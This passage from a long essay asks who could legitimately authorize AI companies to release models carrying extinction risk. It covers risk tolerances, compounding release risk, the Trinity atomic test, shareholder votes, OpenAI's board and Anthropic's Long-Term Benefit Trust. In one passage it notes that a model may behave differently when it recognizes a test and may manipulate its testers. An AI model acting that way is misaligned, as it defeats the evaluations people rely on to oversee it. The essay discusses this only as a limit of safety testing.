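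Aaronson is more skeptical of the demand for permission. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release language models, he asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the car. He also asks what right anyone has to take language models away now. The comparison works for a chatbot that helps students cheat, but not for a system that its own makers think might kill everyone, because carmakers never thought cars might do that.

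People who vote against the risk and lose have a serious complaint, because they are exposed to it anyway. Thompson says that people who lose a vote on taxes must accept the result because they had a say. This only partly answers the complaint, since the losers can campaign to repeal a tax but not to reverse an extinction. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority. It also means that democratic approval would authorize the risk, but some of the people exposed to it would still have a complaint.

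### What a two percent limit allows

Suppose voters are considering a limit of one in a million on the risk. If a model has that chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001, or 8,000, even though the limit sounds extremely cautious. The model would almost certainly kill nobody, and otherwise it would kill everybody, but averaging these outcomes lets voters compare the risk with others.

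Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths very serious weight but does not treat them as decisive. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to the problem in Pascal's Wager, where a terrible enough outcome can dominate every decision, however unlikely it is. Taken literally, this reasoning might even rule out crossing the street. He is sure only that some chances, such as one in 10³⁰, are too small to worry about.

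Aaronson would accept a much higher risk. In his 2023 post he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", which for eight billion people is an expected 160 million deaths. Some readers mistook this risk tolerance for a forecast. Aaronson corrected them in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but also gave a forecast of about the same size. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around two percent. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

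Aaronson described a single bargain, with the answers to everything as the prize. Companies release one model after another, and Häggström warns against applying the two percent afresh to each. If every release carries a probability *p* of catastrophe and the releases are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is two percent, ten releases carry about an 18 percent chance of extinction, and thirty-five carry about a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.98³⁵). To keep the total risk from thirty-five releases down to two percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

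The releases are unlikely to be fully independent. If two models share a hidden flaw and the first turns out to be harmless, that is some evidence that the second will be too, so the total risk would grow more slowly than the formula predicts. But later models are also more capable, so a flaw that did no harm in one may be fatal in the next. The formula is only a rough guide, but it still shows that a series of individually tolerable risks can add up to one that nobody would have accepted.

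An authorizer therefore has to approve a programme of releases with a limit on the total risk. That limit has to cover every developer, since GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models all put the same people at risk. A legislature that let each of five companies take a two percent risk would have accepted a total risk of nearly ten percent.

### When the probability is in dispute

These calculations assume that *p* is known, but informed people disagree enormously about its value for AI. Häggström reports that Amodei put the risk at between 10 and 25 percent in 2023, and Häggström's own estimate for AI development is also in double digits. Aaronson's estimate of two percent was for a slightly different question, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

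If the size of the risk is in dispute, so is what people have agreed to. Voters who accept a two percent risk have not accepted one of 20 percent, even if the company sincerely believes the lower figure. Whoever controls the estimate in effect controls the permission, so the company seeking approval should not produce the estimate. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their safety tests can show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Testing also requires running the model, which exposes the testers to any skill it has at manipulating people even before its release.

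An estimate can also be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explored this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Suppose also that there is a one percent chance of a serious mistake in their reasoning, and that the danger would then be one in a thousand. The overall probability is

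0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the published figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, and the scientists who made the calculation are not the best people to judge that possibility.

Voters can decide in advance how much risk to accept, who should estimate it, and what happens when the estimators disagree, although they cannot settle such disputes by voting on the probability. For example, they could require a company to stop whenever a credible independent estimate exceeded the limit. This rule would give a cautious minority of experts a great deal of power, but the alternative is to let the company proceed based on the most optimistic estimate.

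### The Trinity test

Scientists and officials have faced a decision like this before. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert. The Trinity test raised fears of an unlikely danger to everyone on Earth and of radioactive fallout on people living nearby.

The physicist Edward Teller raised the first at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. He suggested that the bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, causing more nuclei to fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran a related laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that they thought further experiments were necessary (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).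 Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, the project's leading theorist, examined the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely.

The question was whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Hot air gives off X-rays, and because the atmosphere is transparent to them, the energy escapes. In a secret report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that the losses would always exceed the gains, even if nitrogen nuclei reacted much more readily than expected. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

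Häggström quotes that sentence to show that the project's leaders went ahead despite unresolved doubts. But the report dates from August 1946, so it is poor evidence of what they knew at the time of the test in July 1945. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein mentions an unpublished report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943, but he has seen only a reference to it.

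Participants later disagreed about how certain they had been. Bethe told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the idea was "absolute nonsense" and that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite. Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could rule out ignition, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because it had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein points out that Teller had a reason to exaggerate, since he wanted to make the hydrogen bomb look safe. When James Conant, a senior official, saw the flash of the test, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

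In an often-repeated story from 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test only after calculating that the chance of disaster was acceptably small. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, while Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, gives a threshold of three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, these figures imply roughly 800 and 7,000 expected deaths, respectively. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. The story is therefore weak evidence that anyone set a numerical limit.

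It is clearer who made the decisions. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, ordered the test for 16 July so that President Truman would know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), a history written at Los Alamos. A storm delayed the test from four o'clock in the morning to half past five, and Groves and the scientists decided between them when it was safe enough. Truman badly wanted the result, but Daniel Ellsberg reported in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the danger of ignition with civilian authorities. Hitler did hear of a similar danger, though that was not why Germany failed to build a bomb. Ball recounts that Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue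 without limit and got no clear answer.

No one asked the people of New Mexico about the fallout either. Thousands of people lived within 40 miles of the site, though it looked empty on a map, and some lived only 12 miles away, according to National Geographic's *U.S. lawmakers move urgently to recognize survivors of the first atomic bomb*. A documentary described in ABC News' *'We were expendable'* puts the number within 150 miles at about half a million. The National Park Service's *Trinity Test Downwinders* confirms that the project's leaders told none of these residents about the test or the possible exposure. The construction workers also did not know what they were building.

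Groves's staff planned for the danger in secret. Carr found that they kept 144 soldiers ready to evacuate residents and had written a false press release that would blame the evacuation on exploding gas shells. Three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose of radiation, "even [on] the most extreme assumptions". Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that doctors and a meteorologist objected that the weather might spread fallout over the civilian population, but nobody was evacuated.

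A federal study in 2010 found that public exposure rates had exceeded modern safety standards by up to a factor of 10,000, according to the National Security Archive, but the study did not reach firm conclusions about health effects. A statement submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) reports that infant deaths downwind rose sharply in 1945, in contrast to a steady decline over the two decades from 1940. A single year's rise proves little by itself, but those deaths might have been investigated at the time if parents and doctors had known about the test.

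Bethe was right about the atmosphere. Wellerstein describes a 1979 paper showing that no nuclear explosion could set off a spreading fusion reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. But in 1945 everyone outside a small group had to rely on that group's judgement without knowing it, so the test may have wronged them even though the atmosphere was never at risk. The physicist Percy Bridgman saw the problem in 1946, when the government was preparing to explode a bomb under water. He admitted knowing little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" seemed very weak. He worried mainly that the public would turn against science if it learned how casually scientists had treated the danger.

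An AI company has a weaker case than Bethe had. He could compare the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and other physicists could check his work. No comparable calculation shows that a future AI system will be safe.

### Nobody left to ask

The people harmed by the Trinity test could complain about it. New Mexicans who developed cancer after the test became eligible for federal compensation in July 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The compensation came eighty years late, after many victims had died, but a government still existed to pay it and people were alive to receive it. If the test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to investigate what Bethe calculated or what Groves ordered.

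In most dirty-hands cases, such as undercover policing, accountability afterwards can make up for some weaknesses of advance approval. After human extinction there would be no court, no voters and no victims to compensate. The threat of punishment would not deter anyone from causing it either, because nobody would be left to punish the executive if it happened, and he might well be rich and admired if it did not.

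A state can punish reckless AI releases that happen to do no harm, just as it punishes drunk drivers who get home safely. This would give companies a reason to be careful, but the state could only punish gambles that humanity survives. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would still leave courts and governments to deal with those responsible, while a lasting loss of human control might leave billions of people alive but unable to hold anyone accountable.

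Everyone could in theory receive payment in advance for bearing the risk, but a payment that people never agreed to take does not establish their consent. For a risk of extinction, advance approval must therefore serve every purpose that approval and later review normally serve together. The people bearing the risk can withdraw their approval between releases, but they must obtain the evidence, the limits and the power to refuse before any release that could kill them.

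## Shareholders

Shareholders have the most obvious claim to authorize what a company does. They normally elect the board, which gives executives their power, so in Thompson's terms they look like the principals. A board could in theory ask them to approve a dangerous model before its release. The force of their approval would depend on what they are entitled to approve.

### What shareholders decide

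Anthropic and Meta are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business. Shareholders elect directors and must approve a few fundamental changes, such as most mergers. They can also propose resolutions, but these are usually requests, which the board may ignore even if a majority votes for them.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official filings of Google's parent company, lists everything that shareholders voted on in June. They elected ten directors, confirmed the auditor, enlarged the staff share plan and cast an advisory vote on executive pay, which they do only once every three years. They also rejected ten proposals from other shareholders. No item on the ballot let them decide whether Google should release a particular model or how much risk it could take. They did re-elect the directors who oversee such decisions, but that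 no more authorizes a release than electing the politician in Walzer's example authorized him to order torture.

Shareholders could lose even the power to make requests. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put eligible shareholder proposals to a vote, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* by the pseudonymous governance blogger Mr. CorpGov (2026). Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through that year.

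### What ratification can excuse

Shareholders have one power that sounds more like authorization. If directors have wronged the company, for instance by approving a deal in which they had a personal interest, shareholders can vote to ratify what they did, which usually protects the directors from a claim on the company's behalf.

Courts set strict conditions on shareholder ratification. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders must be fully informed, and that they ratify only the conduct that directors specifically ask them to approve. In *In re Investors Bancorp* (2017), shareholders had approved a plan that let directors award themselves shares up to a limit. The same court held that this general approval did not protect the particular awards from challenge. Coady's debt collector is in much the same position as those directors, since his contract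 does not cover everything he might do under it.

Britain's Companies Act 2006 adds that a director's own votes do not count towards ratifying his wrongs. But the Act allows shareholders to ratify only wrongs "in relation to the company". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others, an agent who injures an outsider remains liable to the outsider even if the principal authorized the act. If every shareholder in a chemical company voted to let it leak waste into a river, they could hardly complain afterwards, but the people downstream could still sue the company and the managers who ordered the leak.

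The law here distinguishes between principals and victims roughly as Thompson does. Shareholders can forgive wrongs to themselves but not to strangers, even if they unanimously approve an AI release.

### A $10,000 stake

Shareholders also have little incentive to protect strangers. Suppose an investor owns $10,000 of stock in an AI company and expects a new model to raise its value by 20 percent if all goes well. If it goes badly, the model will kill a great many strangers and bankrupt the company. She will either gain $2,000 or lose $10,000. She cannot lose more because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts.

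If *p* is the probability of disaster, she breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × 2,000 = *p* × 10,000,

which gives *p* = 1/6. If she thinks only about money, she should therefore accept any chance of disaster below about 17 percent. At the two percent that Aaronson would tolerate in exchange for the answers to everything, her expected profit is 0.98 × $2,000 − 0.02 × $10,000, or $1,760. The answer is the same whether the disaster kills a thousand people or a hundred million.

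Even a very rich company could not pay for a disaster of that kind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's funds at $131 billion. The new shares it offered in November were worth about another $79 billion. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, about 21,000 deaths would use up both sums. Insurance might not cover the rest. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic warned in the filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The remaining losses would fall on the victims, or on any government that chose to help them.

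Human extinction is different because the shareholder would die too, which gives her a reason for caution that the calculation leaves out. But unlike her neighbours, she has agreed to the risk, in return for a possible profit.

Lawmakers could change the incentive. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders liable for a company's unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. Shareholders would have a good reason to watch the company's risks. But outsiders would still have no say in those risks, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody could collect the damages.

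### Shareholders as citizens

The investor in this example is unusually selfish. Many shareholders care about other people, and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think companies should take this into account. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they respond to Milton Friedman's view that a company should make as much money as it lawfully can and let shareholders spend their share on good causes. They argue that this works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, a retailer sells high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder who wants fewer killings may do more good by getting the retailer to stop than by giving her dividends to a gun-control campaign. Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should serve what shareholders want overall, including their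 moral aims, and should let them vote on what that is.

This argument fits AI well, since no charity could reverse a catastrophe. Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales also argued in *Exit versus Voice* (2022) that voting can lead companies to behave well even if most shareholders care only slightly about others, as long as each has only a little money in any one company. Suppose that delaying a model would reduce the value of our investor's stake by five percent, or $500, and would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people by one percentage point. The delay would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, so she should vote for it if she would pay 50 cents to save a stranger's life.

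Pension and index funds strengthen the case. According to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, about 58 percent of American families owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts. A fund that owns shares across the whole market also has a financial reason to restrain any company that might wreck the economy.

But companies count votes by share, not by person, and people own very unequal numbers of shares. The economist Edward Wolff calculated that the richest tenth of American households held 84 percent of the value of all shares owned by households in 2016, even counting pension accounts and mutual funds. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, two million times as many as our investor. The 42 percent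 of American families who owned no shares in 2022 had no vote, and most people in poor countries have none either.

Many savers who own shares through a fund do not vote them, because the fund's managers vote on their behalf. American law requires the manager of a private pension plan to act solely in the interest of the plan's members. A manager who gave up returns to protect people outside the plan could be breaking the law, unless she could show that the members would benefit too.

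Hart and Zingales give good reasons to let shareholders vote on more things, and doing so might make companies safer. But a shareholder who votes for a delay out of concern for strangers is not their representative, because they did not choose her and cannot replace her if she changes her mind.

### Votes on AI

Shareholders have had several chances to show this concern. The proposals about AI at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 dealt mostly with data, misinformation and chatbots, and all of them failed. The founders of both companies hold shares that carry ten votes each. At Alphabet, these shares make up 6.9 percent of all shares but have 58.9 percent of the votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to a shareholder's statement in *Annual Vote Regarding Executive Pay at Meta (FACEBOOK,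 INC.)*, a page published by PRI, a network of responsible investors.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official vote count, and Mr. CorpGov, in *Meta AGM Results*, worked out what would have happened without Zuckerberg's votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* makes a similar calculation for Alphabet by removing all the super-voting shares, assuming their holders voted with the board. Microsoft is a useful comparison because it has only one class of voting share. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports a 2025 vote at Microsoft on customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services.

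| Company and year | Proposal | In favour | Estimate without super-voting shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data usage | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | One share, one vote | 31.10% | 95.9% |
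| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data usage | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta, 2026 | Change the dual-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on human rights checks, including misuse of AI | Over 26% | Not applicable |

Founders' votes decided whether shares should carry equal votes, but every AI proposal at Alphabet and Meta would have lost even without them. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that shareholder proposals at American companies received average support of 27.9 percent in 2026. With the founders' votes removed, some AI proposals received more than that and others less.

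Even if the proposals had passed, they would have achieved little. Shareholders requested an annual report on risks to the company and "to public welfare" in an earlier version of Alphabet's data proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet would have had to describe those risks but not reduce them. The proposal on the Audit Committee came closer to real oversight. Alphabet's board opposed it partly on the ground that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee the previous October.

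Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a whole country, is probably the nearest thing to a public shareholder. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, writes that the fund and a coalition of more than 40 investors backed a proposal for Alphabet to report on how governments use its cloud and AI services. The coalition managed $1.15 trillion but held less than one percent of Alphabet's shares. The proposal won 6.01 percent of the vote, or an estimated 18.5 percent excluding the super-voting shares.

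For 2027, some investors are pressing the companies about financial returns. SOC Investment Group (2026) has asked Amazon to disclose the return on its AI spending, which will make up most of a capital budget of about $220 billion this year, and has filed similar proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The group notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that even the leading AI labs acknowledge "perhaps existential" risks to society, but its proposals concern whether the investment is paying off. That is a reasonable question for investors, but it also suggests that hearing about a danger to the public is not enough to make people represent the public.

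### Who controls Anthropic's votes

Anthropic's public shareholders have less power than Microsoft's. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they buy Class A shares with one vote each. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, however many Class A shares exist. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google, which have invested heavily in Anthropic, mostly hold nonvoting shares.

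The public's votes could decide a matter only if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, in which case its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' control ends when fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days. Until then they can give away nearly all their wealth without giving up the vote, and each has pledged to donate 80 percent of their stake. This may weaken the financial temptation in the $10,000 example, since the Class F share pays no dividends and the founders would have less money at stake in their other shares. But it also makes them answerable to fewer people.

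Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, so people who are affected but own no shares cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least two percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two hundred people with $10,000 of shares each could therefore bring a case.

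### If shareholders did vote on a release

Most of these defects could be fixed. Anthropic could abolish the founders' share, ask shareholders to approve a particular series of models up to a stated total risk, promise to abide by a refusal, and let them withdraw their approval later. Such a vote could pass the tests of specificity, freedom to refuse and accountability, which present arrangements mostly fail. A shareholder who objects now can sell, but the company carries on with somebody else owning the shares.

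The company would also have to tell shareholders more about the danger. Anthropic has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down and mentions existential risk only briefly. A prospectus mainly describes risks to the investment, and Chakravorti complains that it covers little of what could hurt everyone else (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public, which shareholders could also use.

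None of these reforms would make shareholders act for the people who bear the risk. A woman in Lagos who owns no shares would have no vote in the reformed company, and nobody would have a duty to vote on her behalf. If Anthropic gave one share to every person on Earth and bought back all the others, a majority of shareholders might be able to authorize the risk, but only because their vote would then be a world referendum.

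## Boards and trustees who say they serve humanity

Unlike shareholders, some of the people who supervise AI companies say they act for the good of everyone, including a woman in Lagos who owns no shares. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests before his own. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to a similar purpose. A board that really put humanity first would not have a selfish investor's reason to risk strangers' lives, but it might still lack those strangers' permission to take the risk.

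### Beneficiaries and principals

If a grandmother leaves money in trust for a two-year-old girl and names a lawyer as trustee, the girl is the lawyer's beneficiary. He must manage the money carefully and loyally, and if he steals it, someone can sue him on her behalf. But she did not choose him and cannot give him orders, and if he makes a sensible investment that fails, nobody would say she took the gamble. A client who orders her stockbroker to make the same investment does take the gamble, even if he advised against it, because she is his principal.

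A trustee can therefore owe me care, and give it, even if I never authorized anything he does. His duty to me gives him a reason to act well, but it isn't evidence that I agreed to his actions.

Political theorists also use the word "trustee" for a representative who follows his own judgement instead of his voters' instructions. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him in 1774, that he would be this kind of representative. He still needed their votes to keep his seat, and he withdrew from the 1780 election because he had so little support there. The trustees of an AI company can also follow their own judgement, but the public doesn't elect them.

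The lawyer also has power only over the girl's money, so he could not enter her in a dangerous drug trial, however good the odds. Her parents might be able to, because she is too young to decide for herself. Most of the people who would bear the risk from AI are adults who can decide for themselves, so that reason does not justify letting a trustee choose for them.

### Representatives nobody elected

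Some political theorists think people can represent others without an election. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), Michael Saward argues that representation begins when somebody claims to stand for a group and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented many Africans who had no voice. Bono admitted they had not asked him to, but hoped they were glad he did. Saward thinks such a claim gains legitimacy if the people it concerns can hear it, are free to object to it, and accept it. This could matter for AI because elected politicians have little reason to speak for foreigners, and an unelected person might do it better.

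Laura Montanaro adds a stricter condition in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012). She distinguishes the people whose interests are at stake from the people who give a representative power. A charity that speaks for the poor but depends on donors will probably answer to the donors. Montanaro thinks a self-appointed representative can be democratic if the people affected can empower it and hold it to account by some means other than voting. The Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium, which residents of New Mexico founded in 2005 to seek compensation for the Trinity test, is a plausible example. Nobody elected its founders, but their neighbours could join them or contradict them in public.

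At their best, the trustees of an AI company could do something similar by telling the public what they were asking of the company, listening to objections from many countries, and resigning if the people they spoke for rejected them. They could then fairly claim to argue on humanity's behalf in the boardroom.

Accepting a danger on people's behalf goes much further than arguing for them. Bono could ask rich governments to cancel African debts, and Africans could object if he misjudged what they wanted, but he could not have agreed for them to the trial of a risky vaccine. The more an unelected representative can give away, the more it matters that the people affected can stop him beforehand.

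Jennifer Rubenstein, whose work on aid agencies supplied the idea of "spattered hands", doubts that representation is the right standard. *Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014) argues that critics should ask whether organizations like Oxfam misuse their power, and that it is beside the point that nobody elected them. This is a sensible way to judge a company's directors, but it gives up the claim that they act with anyone's consent. Her earlier idea of "surrogate accountability" is more useful here. When people cannot punish a powerful body that wrongs them, a third party may be able to do it for them.

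### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its commercial work into a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors had no vote on the board, so the directors seemed free to put the public before profit.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him had left the board.

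The episode shows how fragile a board's power can be, but it was not a clear case of directors refusing a dangerous model. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the directors could not have authorized that release, because they did not know about it beforehand.

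Montanaro's distinction helps explain what went wrong. The directors owed their duty to humanity, but they explained so little that people could not have judged whether to support them. The objections that counted came from the staff and Microsoft, whose work and money the company depended on.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they protect the assets of charities. In May 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. On 28 October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

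The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, set conditions. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards and can halt a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's, whose meetings he may observe. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least one more of its directors was not on the corporation's board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

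These conditions gave the committee a more definite power over a dangerous model than shareholders have anywhere. But the conditions also allowed most of the Foundation's directors to serve on the corporation's board, and so to supervise themselves. They did not require the committee to consult anyone outside OpenAI before allowing a release.

Jennings and Bonta acted as surrogates in Rubenstein's sense, since members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose. Although voters in two American states had elected them, the attorneys general were enforcing a charity's duties to the public and did not accept any risk on the public's behalf.

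### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose the first members of its Trust in 2023. Since then, the trustees have served one-year terms and elected their own successors, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The Trust had four members by late October 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) names the chair as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who said that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help AI benefit humanity.

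Trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg, so they have less to gain from a hasty release than most people at the company. But a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, though nothing suggests that he did anything improper.

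The Trust's main power, which it holds through a special share, is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so it can ask its directors to intervene. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions.

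The Trust had not been using all of this power. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. As loops points out, the chief executive normally breaks a tie. Dario Amodei could therefore have decided the matter if the two groups had disagreed about a release.

Beneficiaries have even less standing here than the girl in the example. In 2023, the legal scholars and lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman described the arrangement as a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries who can enforce it. Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Large enough supermajorities of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.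 Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental design.

Lichtenberg reports that the Trust's power still has no end date but can be amended. Outsiders could not easily check how the override worked, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by 7 October 2026. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that allowed the trustees to be overridden, and inferred that the override must be in the unpublished agreement. Even if the Trust's special share passed to someone with no duty to humanity, Anthropic's directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But those provisions require directors to balance several interests, without requiring anyone's consent to a risk.

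### How much risk the companies accept

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework that describes which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Directors and trustees therefore do not normally decide from scratch how much danger to allow. Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a senior safety officer decided whether to deploy a model, and told the board and the Trust before going ahead.

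People ought to be able to learn from a framework what they would be consenting to. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions, with equal weight for each of these four parts. A practice that a company did not mention scored 0 percent, and an exemplary one scored 100. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

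Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Scores for setting a risk tolerance were lower. Meta led with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and the other companies, including Anthropic, scored below 10. None of the twelve stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity.

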